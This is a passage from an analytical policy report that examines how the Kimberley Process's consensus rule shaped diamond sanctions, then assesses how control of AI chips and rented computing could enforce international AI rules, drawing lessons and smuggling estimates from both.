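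But allies tend to object together. Suppose the 60 participants form six blocs of ten, and in each bloc either everyone objects or no one does. If each bloc has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, the proposal passes 89 per cent of the time (0.98^6), although each participant is as likely to object as before. The simple formula therefore overstates how often ordinary business should fail.

The formula overstates the chance that a suspension will pass, because it gives the accused country the same chance of objecting as any other. If that country has a 90 per cent chance of objecting and the other 59 have a 2 per cent chance each, the proposal passes only 3 per cent of the time.

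Taking away the accused country's vote would raise the chance back to 30 per cent. But if the country has four allies, each independently having an even chance of objecting, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Even if the four always act together, the chance is only 16 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why removing one veto helps a lot against an isolated country and very little against one with allies.

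### Excluding the accused, or everyone with an interest

Zimbabwe had such allies. In an essay for IHRB, Smillie blamed South Africa "and other friends of Robert Mugabe" for blocking suspension, and Namibia held the chair when participants discussed the inspectors' findings. Excluding only Zimbabwe's vote would have left those governments free to object. Excluding Russia from the 2022 debate would likewise have left four objectors.

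The reform would have mattered more for Venezuela, which was protected mostly by its own veto. Without that veto, other participants could have insisted on a timetable or a review mission before accepting its self-suspension. The Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic did not use their vetoes, so taking those vetoes away would have changed nothing.

Participants could go further and require any government with a conflict of interest to stand aside. A narrow version might cover only governments with a financial stake in the accused country's diamonds. It would miss allies like Namibia, whose support for Zimbabwe seems to have been mainly political. It would also miss Mali and the Central African Republic, whose strong interest was their reliance on Russian military contractors rather than diamonds.

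A broad rule requiring participants with a conflict of interest to stand aside would exclude too many of them. India's cutters need Russian stones, and Dubai and Antwerp compete for the rough diamond trade, so India, the UAE and the EU would all have to stand aside in a case against Russia. A ban would then depend on customs officers whose governments had no part in the decision. Zimbabwe could also have argued that the United States should stand aside, because it had sanctions on the state mining company and wanted to chair the KP. Participants would first have to decide who had a conflict, and under the present rules that decision would need consensus.

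Recusal would be easier to apply to the Chair, whose interests are usually known before a case arises. When the KP reopened the Central African Republic's diamond trade in 2024, the Chair also ran the Dubai free zone through which most of the country's legal diamonds had passed. Another official could have handled the case without any change to how participants vote.

### What a majority would have done

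The KP's founders considered voting. Smillie quotes an August 2001 working document that required consensus for decisions on substance but only a simple majority for procedural ones. The same draft included an alternative that would have allowed votes on substance too if consensus failed. The negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure, so they settled for telling the Chair to "conduct consultations".

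Smillie's June 2010 plan revived the alternative of voting. Participants would try for consensus first. If they failed, a simple majority of the voting participants present could decide most questions, but it would take 75 per cent to add, remove or suspend a participant, or to impose other interim measures. The diamond industry was open to something similar. Global Policy Forum's *The Blood Diamond is Making a Comeback* (2010) quotes Eli Izhakoff, then president of the World Diamond Council, as suggesting a majority of two-thirds or 75 per cent.

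The KP had 49 participants when it met in Tel Aviv. If all of them voted, 17 could block a two-thirds majority and 13 could block a 75 per cent majority. Most African governments, India, China and Russia wanted to allow exports from Marange, so a vote to suspend Zimbabwe would probably have failed under either threshold. Suspension had had a better chance in November 2009, when feeling against Zimbabwe was strongest, but nobody counted votes then, and many African governments would surely have opposed it.

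Majority voting might well have helped Zimbabwe, because the consensus rule gave its opponents most of their leverage, a point the rule's critics rarely mention. The United States, Canada and Australia could block exports at Tel Aviv because each had a veto. In a vote, they would have needed many more allies. Smillie's plan does not make clear whether lifting an interim measure would take 75 per cent or a simple majority. If a simple majority had been enough, participants could probably have approved regular exports in June 2010, 17 months before they did.

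The Central African Republic's suspension in 2013 passed easily under the consensus rule, partly because silence counted as consent. If it had needed the active support of half of all participants, the 19 supporters listed in the notice would have been too few. More governments might have voted for it if their votes had been needed, but consensus can be easier to reach than a majority when most participants do not care about a case.

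That suspension might have been easier to lift by majority vote. Russia tried to end it while chairing the KP in 2020 and 2021, and consensus was one of the obstacles. A majority could perhaps have reopened more districts years earlier. Miners and licensed traders would have welcomed this, but so would Wagner, which was then moving into the diamond business.

Venezuela would probably have lost a vote on expulsion in 2008. It produced few diamonds and had exhausted almost everyone's patience, though the African delegations that had coaxed it back might have preferred to keep talking. Congo would probably have lost a vote in 2004 too, and the result would have been the same as that of the Chair's notice.

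Suspending Russia would have required 45 of 60 votes under Smillie's plan, or 40 under a two-thirds rule. Only six participants sponsored the discussion in 2022. More might have voted for a sanction, but India, China, the UAE and many African producers had shown no sign of wanting one. A simple-majority rule for procedural questions, as in the 2001 draft, could at most have put Ukraine's item on the agenda.

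So majority voting would have made the biggest difference to small countries with few friends, against which the KP was already able to act.

### Who wants to keep the veto?

A country that depends on diamonds, such as Botswana, has good reason to fear being outvoted, because other participants could cut off much of its revenue at almost no cost to themselves. Producers' appeals to sovereignty therefore reflect a real concern, even if governments also use them to avoid scrutiny.

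Western governments have as much reason to fear a vote. The EU has 27 member states but counts as one participant, so its vote would equal Armenia's. African producers would be a large bloc. IDEX's *WDC Chief* gives the African Diamond Producers Association 15 member countries, while JCK gives it 22. Under Smillie's plan, 13 of 51 voting participants could block a suspension, so even 15 members would be enough if all were KP participants and voted together.

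The countries that win a majority vote may also not account for most of the market. If 56 participants voted to suspend Russia but India, China and the UAE refused to comply, Russian miners could still sell to India, which cuts most of the world's diamonds. Consensus at least ensures that no government present opposed a measure strongly enough to block it. A voting rule could require the support of the main importers as well as a majority, but this would restore the veto for the governments with the most to lose from a ban.

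Some campaigners also had doubts about majority voting. Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness told the news service IRIN in 2010 that outright majority voting could leave civil society "without a voice", as Global Policy Forum reported. Civil society groups are observers and cannot vote, but under consensus they need to persuade only one government to block a bad decision. Dunnebacke preferred to keep consensus for most matters and perhaps use majority votes for non-compliance. This compromise makes sense, but accused governments value their veto most in non-compliance cases.

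### Why the rule is so hard to change

Changing the consensus rule requires consensus, so any government that expects to face suspension one day can block the change. Even governments with good records might hesitate, because they would be giving up a veto permanently without knowing who would be in the majority ten years later.

Smillie thought the KP could adapt anyway. He pointed out that participants had added inspections and a Participation Committee after 2002, despite warnings against reopening the core document. He also noted that the dictionary definition of consensus includes "general agreement", which need not mean unanimity. But the 2003 rules of procedure define consensus as the absence of a formal objection, so a Chair who relied on the looser meaning would invite a dispute like the one over Yamba's notices.

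The veto applies to much more than sanctions. Each year the Chair circulates a draft resolution on the KP for the UN General Assembly. In 2009, according to Smillie, Venezuela and Zimbabwe each insisted on removing every reference to itself, and China insisted on removing every reference to human rights. The General Assembly then adopted a text that left out the issues participants had spent two years arguing about.

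Participants can sometimes work around the consensus rule by changing what happens when they disagree. For example, they could approve a country's exports for one year at a time, so that exports would stop unless everyone agreed to renew the approval. The country would have to accept this arrangement first, as Zimbabwe accepted its work plan in 2009, and a country that feels secure will refuse.

### Fourteen years of trying to change the definition

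The consensus rule has affected attempts to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. In 2012 the KP's American Chair, Gillian Milovanovic, failed to get agreement on a wider definition at a meeting in New York, according to World Politics Review's *For Kimberley Process, Next Challenge is Broadening Mandate on Conflict Diamonds*.

Bruffaerts (2015) studied why such efforts failed and named consensus as only one of several causes. Some governments had argued that human rights lay outside the KP's mandate, which left reformers no place to raise them. Several also feared setting a precedent on human rights. And the proposal came up during a dispute over sanctions, when many African governments suspected Western ones of neo-colonial motives. A majority vote would not have removed those suspicions. It might not have produced a wider definition either, since Smillie's essay for IHRB listed the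 EU, Russia and South Africa among the opponents of making human rights a KP standard.

In 2017 participants set up a committee on review and reform, whose top priority was the definition of conflict diamonds, according to the World Diamond Council's *A work in progress*. The committee divided its work among four sub-committees, including one on amending the core document and another on strengthening inspections (World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process*). Stéphane Fischler, then the council's president, thought participants were very close to a new definition in 2019, but they could not agree on one at that year's Plenary in New Delhi. His successor, Edward Asscher, told delegates in 2022 that another failure was "not an option".

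The next round lasted three years and had some success. Participants finished work on the core document, compliance and governance, and wrote guidelines for supporting mining communities, according to Observer24's *Kimberley Process marks ‘breakthrough’ in expanding definition*. In May 2025 the African producers' association proposed a new definition, and some participants declared a breakthrough. In *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition said it could not see where the breakthrough was.

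### Dubai, November 2025

The text put to the Dubai Plenary would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, organised criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state groups. According to Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, it would also have added armed conflict and "systematic or widespread violence" to the scheme's scope. Violence by a government's own army or police would have remained outside that scope.

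Every African government present supported the text, but the EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine opposed it because it left out state actors (JCK, *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”*, 2025). The United States did not attend. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (2025), Bin Sulayem counted 30 participants in favour and blamed only four opponents at that week's ministerial meeting. He defended consensus elsewhere, but in these remarks he was much harsher, telling delegates that it must not become an "alibi for paralysis".

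If only the 30 supporters and the six opponents named by JCK had voted, the text would have won 83 per cent of the votes. But those 30 votes would have been one short of a majority of all 60 participants. How a voting rule counts a majority can therefore matter as much as the decision to have a voting rule.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The text would have extended the definition to mercenaries such as Wagner, whom the existing wording leaves out when they fight for a government. Feriel Zerouki, the World Diamond Council's president, argued that treaties do not use the term "state actors" and that the KP should follow the UN's language on non-state armed groups. Jaff Bamenjo of the civil society coalition replied that excusing governments would lower the KP's standards. The Western governments may also have worried that once participants had adopted a definition limited to non-state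 groups, any government could veto a second change to include states.

Russia made a compromise even less likely. Hans Merket of IPIS told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. He thought everyone had known from the start that the attempt was hopeless. If he was right, the negotiators spent three years on the wording of a definition that could not pass because of the disagreement over the war in Ukraine.

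Participants also failed to choose a Chair for 2026. Israel had blocked a bid by Qatar earlier in the year, and Zimbabwe withdrew its own at the last minute. The UAE offered to stay on as Chair for a third year, but South Africa objected because the scheme relies on rotating chairs. Chairing is expensive, since the country has to host two international meetings.

The deadlock over the chair ended shortly before Christmas, when participants unanimously approved India (JCK (2026)). They had begun a written procedure on 5 December, according to GJEPC (2025).

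### New Delhi, December 2026

The following Plenary had much the same result. Participants approved the secretariat's budget for 2027 and a way to fund it until 2029, chose Armenia as Chair for 2028, and agreed on what to do if there is no vice-chair to take over. But they did not agree on a definition. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's new president, had urged them on the opening day to settle it that week.

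What happens when participants fail to agree explains much of this difference. The KP could hardly function without a budget or a Chair, and nearly every participant wants certificates to remain valid, so they have a reason to compromise before time runs out. But if they cannot agree on a new definition, the old one stays in force and trade continues. That suits governments that do not want the KP to examine their soldiers' conduct, and the EU can tolerate it because it already bans Russian diamonds under its own law.

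Zerouki had expected the definition to wait for the next reform cycle, which starts in 2028. But VanderLinden said the council would ask Ghana to take up the question when it becomes Chair in 2027, IDEX Online reported.

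## How could access to compute be used to enforce rules on AI?

Training and running AI models requires compute, meaning advanced chips and data centres. Countries that control the supply of compute could reserve it for countries that follow agreed rules on AI. The United States already withholds compute from some countries, but it decides alone and mainly aims to hold back China. Researchers have proposed clubs of states that would tie access to shared safety rules, but no such club exists yet.

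### Why chips are a possible lever

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Unlike software, which anyone can copy in seconds, chips are physical objects, so a seller can count them and a government can require a licence before they cross a border.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The memory that sits beside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Some of these companies are harder to replace than others. Google and others design their own AI chips, so a buyer can sometimes do without Nvidia, but a factory that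 loses access to ASML's newest machines has no other supplier.

American technology is used at nearly every step of chipmaking, and the US government relies on this to control chips that never enter the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and it applies the rule to advanced AI chips worldwide. It also requires a contract factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is an approved company or the factory can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese firm to order chips through an obscure middleman.

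### Three things a supplier can withhold

| | How soon it hurts | What the target can still do |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Deliveries stop in days, but the target falls behind over a year or more | Use the chips it has, smuggle more, or make its own |
| Rented computing | Within hours, if the provider closes the account | Rent elsewhere, perhaps under another name |
| Support and updates | Probably months | Do its own repairs and keep the old software |

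A ban on new chips leaves the target with every chip it already owns. Suppose a country would otherwise have doubled its computing power each year. After one year without deliveries, it has half of what it would have had, and after two years, a quarter. Stockpiling a year's supply beforehand would delay each of those points by a year. Such a ban is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous training run that has already begun.

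A cloud provider could stop a customer's AI work by closing its account. The work runs in the provider's data centre, so the customer has no hardware to fall back on. The provider can also cut off one company, or even one project, without affecting the rest of the country. But it has to know who the customer is, and a customer can hide its identity by renting through a shell company.

Chips that a customer already owns still need software updates and spare parts. Without these, the chips keep running, but those that break go out of use, and the newest AI models may run badly on old software. A skilled customer could do much of this maintenance itself. Suppliers could cut off access much faster by building chips that shut down unless somebody renews a permission. Buyers would have good reason to refuse such chips, because a foreign government could switch off computers that a hospital or bank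 relied on, and a hacker might learn to do the same.

### American chip rules in December 2026

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the controls. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the compliance firm Kharon, the rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in the top tier could have bought chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most of the world would have been in the middle tier, where buyers could have obtained more chips by accepting security conditions.

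The rule never came fully into operation. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued for keeping some version of the tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It also suggested using chips as leverage for deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China. It warned that large-scale smuggling would continue if the United States dropped most controls outside China, but that American companies would lose major foreign markets if the controls went too far.

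The next big change concerned China itself. Until January 2026, American officials presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. They now decide case by case, on conditions that the Federal Register (2026) sets out in detail. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of those to customers in the United States;
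- the sales will not delay any order from an American customer;
- the buyer will screen its own remote customers and keep out unauthorised ones;
- an independent American laboratory will test chips from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

The cap is possible only because somebody can count the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the laboratory test also means that chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

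A supplier has little leverage over a government that is turning its chips away. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. Beijing's restrictions are a likely reason, since about 600,000 H200s were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

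The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it was meant to stop customers from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

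"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs roughly 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. That is low for this industry. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before the rule.

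The rule also affects chips that data centres already have. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The United States is using the supply of new chips to influence what operators do with old ones. This could work well on a data centre that plans to expand, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

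BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared buyers there would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months.

The five countries had no vote on any of this. Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

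### Chips in return for promises

Under both the H200 licences and data-centre partnerships in the Gulf, buyers get chips by accepting conditions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to work with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in AI compute (CNAS 2025).

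The United States has also been assembling Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that works on the supply chains for chips and AI. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, an important addition because of ASML. Martindale's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (2026) notes continuing tension, however, over the restrictions in the American MATCH Act. In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

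Pax Silica could grow into a trade-access club, since its members control several of the hardest steps to replace. The clearest membership condition proposed so far is loyalty. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* on a draft letter in which the United States would tell 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

The conditions in these arrangements concern who uses the chips, whether American customers get theirs first, and a country's geopolitical alignment. None requires a buyer to test its AI models for dangerous abilities or to limit what it trains. Governments could attach safety conditions to the same licences if they agreed on what to require, and systems for checking some of those conditions already exist.

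### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for enforcing AI rules through access to compute. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI meets international standards. The IAIO would cover all AI except systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. It would judge governments, which would remain responsible for the companies on their territory.

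In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe how the plan could start with only a few major countries, which would found the organisation, agree on standards and set up a certification process. Any other country could then apply, but it would fail certification if its rules were too lax or if it did not enforce them.

Two of the standards would make the certificate valuable. Certified countries would promise not to import goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and they could also promise not to export specialised chips to those countries. The chip ban looks easier to enforce, because a customs officer can recognise a crate of processors but may not be able to tell whether a car's software contains AI from an uncertified country.

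*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with countries that lack a certificate. A country that exports chips might then keep selling and hope that others will bear the cost of the ban. In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The ban then applies automatically when another country loses its certificate, and an exporting country that wants to keep selling has to change its law and put its own certificate at risk. Harack points out that governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

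This solves one problem by making enforcement the default once a country has lost its certificate. But someone still has to decide to withdraw the certificate, and neither Harack's presentation nor the summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack specifies who would vote or what majority they would need. The organisations they use as models don't settle the question. One of them, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, decides by consensus.

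Under a consensus rule, a single ally could block an offender's suspension, as in the Kimberley Process. If certificates instead had to be renewed by consensus, one hostile government could shut out a country that had broken no rules. A majority vote or a decision by a panel of experts would avoid both problems, but the countries that make the chips might then refuse to carry out a decision they had opposed.

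### A club of democracies, or one that includes China

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group that would begin with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, in which he offered to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

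Countries would have a reward for joining and a penalty for staying out. The founding members already control most of the supply chain, and exclusion would presumably work through their export controls. These are national laws, so the governments of the few supplier countries would have the final say on whether to cut anyone off, whatever voting rule the club adopted. A vote by the other members could only put pressure on the US or Dutch government.

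Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led from the start by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The plan relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust one another. The researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

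An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also aims for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The rules in both plans exist to limit compute, whereas Trager and colleagues use access to compute mainly as a reward for keeping other rules.

That difference changes what exclusion can achieve. When a country loses its certificate under the IAIO plan, its companies lose trade, which gives its government a reason to improve its regulation. But if a country leaves or is expelled from an agreement to prevent superintelligence, inspectors may no longer be able to see what it is training, which is the outcome the agreement most needs to avoid. Expulsion would be an especially weak threat against the United States and China, because the United States designs the leading chips and China is building up its own supply. Each would probably comply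 for fear of what the other would do if the agreement collapsed.

### What could go wrong

One objection is that a club of this sort would give the supplier countries even more power, which they could use for purposes unrelated to safety. Recent American policy makes this a realistic concern. The conditions for H200 sales protect American customers' place in the queue, and the draft letter to 35 countries would have used partnership on AI to pull them away from China. Written standards and an independent judge could limit such uses, but the supplier countries would have to accept those limits. The United States can already grant and refuse chips as it likes, so it would need a good reason to share the decision, such as help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea in closing gaps it cannot close alone.

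Withholding chips also encourages other countries to make their own. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) reported that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time Beijing let in a limited number of H200s. Export controls are unlikely to be the only cause, because China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but they gave Chinese companies a protected market and a pressing reason to buy domestic chips. Beijing then held back American chips even after Washington had agreed to sell them, so restoring access does not necessarily undo the effect.

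The process is slower than it might appear, because Chinese companies still want more computing power than they can get, and several took H200s when they could. But if China makes enough good chips to export them, it could supply any country that a Western club had excluded, and the club's main threat would be much weaker.

Unpredictable rules probably give countries even more reason to build their own chip factories. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States introduced a worldwide system of tiers, dropped it, relaxed its controls on sales to China, and then restricted five more countries. A government might reasonably conclude that it needs its own supply even if it intends to follow every rule. A club that reliably sold chips to countries in good standing would reduce the incentive to build factories, which is an argument for clear procedures on exclusion and readmission.

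Suspending a country would also harm people who did not break the rules. If a country lost its certificate, a careful AI company there would lose access to new chips along with a reckless one, because the IAIO would judge governments, not firms. The November rule has a similar effect in Southeast Asia. A Singaporean company now needs a licence for advanced chips, whereas an American competitor operating in Singapore generally does not, even though neither may have any connection with China. Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other states' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

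Rented computing offers a partial answer, because a provider can cut off one offender and keep serving everyone else in the country. This works when a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes. If the government runs the forbidden project, it can take over other people's chips, so cutting off a single offender may not be enough to stop it.

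## Which lessons from diamonds hold for compute, and which do not?

The KP is a better guide to how a compute club would make decisions than to what effect its sanctions would have. The KP shuts out sellers, who start losing income at once, whereas a compute club would shut out buyers, who would keep the chips they already had. But the club's members would still have to judge one another's conduct, and they would probably have the same trouble doing so as KP members have had.

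Proposals for governing compute usually draw on models other than the diamond trade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on chemical weapons inspections and the Financial Action Task Force. It also cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that no single model fits perfectly. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Any lesson from diamonds is inferred from five cases in a very different trade. People who know the KP well disagree on whether to copy it even for other minerals. Bin Sulayem wants other commodity trades to emulate it, while IPIS and its partners in the civil society coalition warn against repeating its mistakes.

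### Shutting out buyers instead of sellers

Bans on selling diamonds and chips both create a price difference that smugglers can profit from. When a country loses its place in the KP, nobody in the scheme may buy its diamonds, so their price falls and a dealer willing to break the ban can get them cheaply. When suppliers refuse to sell a country chips, its companies will pay extra for them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that banned chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

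Chips are much easier to monitor at the source than diamonds. Diamonds come from many river beds as well as large mines, whereas several critical steps in making AI chips have fewer than three suppliers, according to the Leverhulme Centre. Each chip could also have its own number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that customs officers check shipments against such a registry. A numbered chip would keep its identity for as long as it worked, whereas a diamond loses its link to a certificate once somebody cuts it or mixes it with others.

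Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because they need buildings and electricity. In one alleged smuggling scheme, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country that has only a few hundred. Inspectors caught the Republic of Congo in a similar way, by comparing its diamond exports with what it could mine.

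But neither a registry nor an electricity bill shows what a chip is computing. Diamond inspectors mainly had to find out where stones came from, while a club that wanted to prevent dangerous training would also have to know what companies did with chips they had bought legally.

### How quickly a chip ban takes effect

Suppose a country has 10 per cent of the world's compute when a ban begins. That is roughly China's share. About 10 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone there and 72 per cent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the world's stock doubles every year and the country's stays fixed, its share falls to 5 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after two.

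The real stock has been growing faster than that. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that it grew 2.6-fold in one year. At Li's rate, the country's share would fall to 3.8 per cent after one year and 1.5 per cent after two.

No real ban would stop every chip. Let *a* be the share of the world's new compute that the country still obtains, from its own factories or from smugglers. If the world's stock doubles yearly, the country's share after *t* years is *a* + (10% − *a*) / 2^*t*.

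| Source of new chips | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Smuggling (*a* = 3%) | 10% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Smuggling and domestic factories (*a* = 6%) | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6.5% |

The old stock matters less each year, and the country's share settles near *a*. In the long run, a ban's effectiveness therefore depends on how low suppliers can keep *a*. The 3 per cent for smuggling is close to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips' share of the world's compute by the end of 2025, but the 3 per cent for domestic factories is invented.

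China's actual output is the big uncertainty. One of its largest data centres, which Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, uses several scenarios to compare the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and rented computing and stopped the H200 sales, the ratio in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Under the same strict policy, the ratio in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grew fast. It would also be 5 to 1 in 2030 if American policy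 were more permissive and Chinese production grew slowly. The scenarios suggest that by 2030 Chinese chip production could matter as much as American enforcement.

Old chips fall behind faster than the growth in raw compute suggests. According to Li, the world's compute grew 2.6 times in one year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because newer chips run agents more efficiently.

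A chip ban can keep a country behind its rivals, but it can only delay when the country reaches a given level of ability, because better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of that presumably comes from newer hardware, which the country would miss. But if better methods alone tripled what each chip could do every year, then after two years the country's old chips could do work that would have required nine times as many at the start. The country would be further behind the leaders, but it could build systems that it couldn't build before.

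### How many chips get through

Chip smuggling grew quickly once the controls tightened. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. For 2024, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then estimated the number for 2025, and Epoch AI made estimates for both years. The table gives each central estimate in chips, with the 90 per cent range that Epoch AI reports for it.

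| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | No separate estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling the authorities detect. Trade statistics offer some separate support. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The KP's inspectors found similar gaps in Zimbabwe's figures.

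Those numbers may understate how much smuggled chips matter to China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had the combined power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of China's compute. At the top of its range, the share would be more than half. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. By contrast, he thinks only about 40,000 H200s had legally entered mainland China by November 2026.

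Some diamond bans have leaked much more. Beevor's figures for the Central African Republic imply that smugglers handled more than four-fifths of its diamonds between 2016 and 2020. The KP's supporters, including Bin Sulayem, prefer to cite the fall in conflict diamonds to less than 1 per cent of the market, a figure IPIS and its partners call alleged. But that figure counts only stones that fit the definition of conflict diamonds, and most smuggled diamonds do not. The global share is misleading for chips too, because 3 per cent of the world's compute is a lot for one country.

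The same rate of leakage can also do more harm with chips. A rebel army that lost nine-tenths of its diamond income to a ban could probably afford far fewer weapons, but a government that obtained a tenth of the chips it wanted could put them all into one project. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would fill one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. A compute club that aimed to prevent a single dangerous training run would therefore need much tighter controls than the KP has achieved.

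### Inspect before admitting

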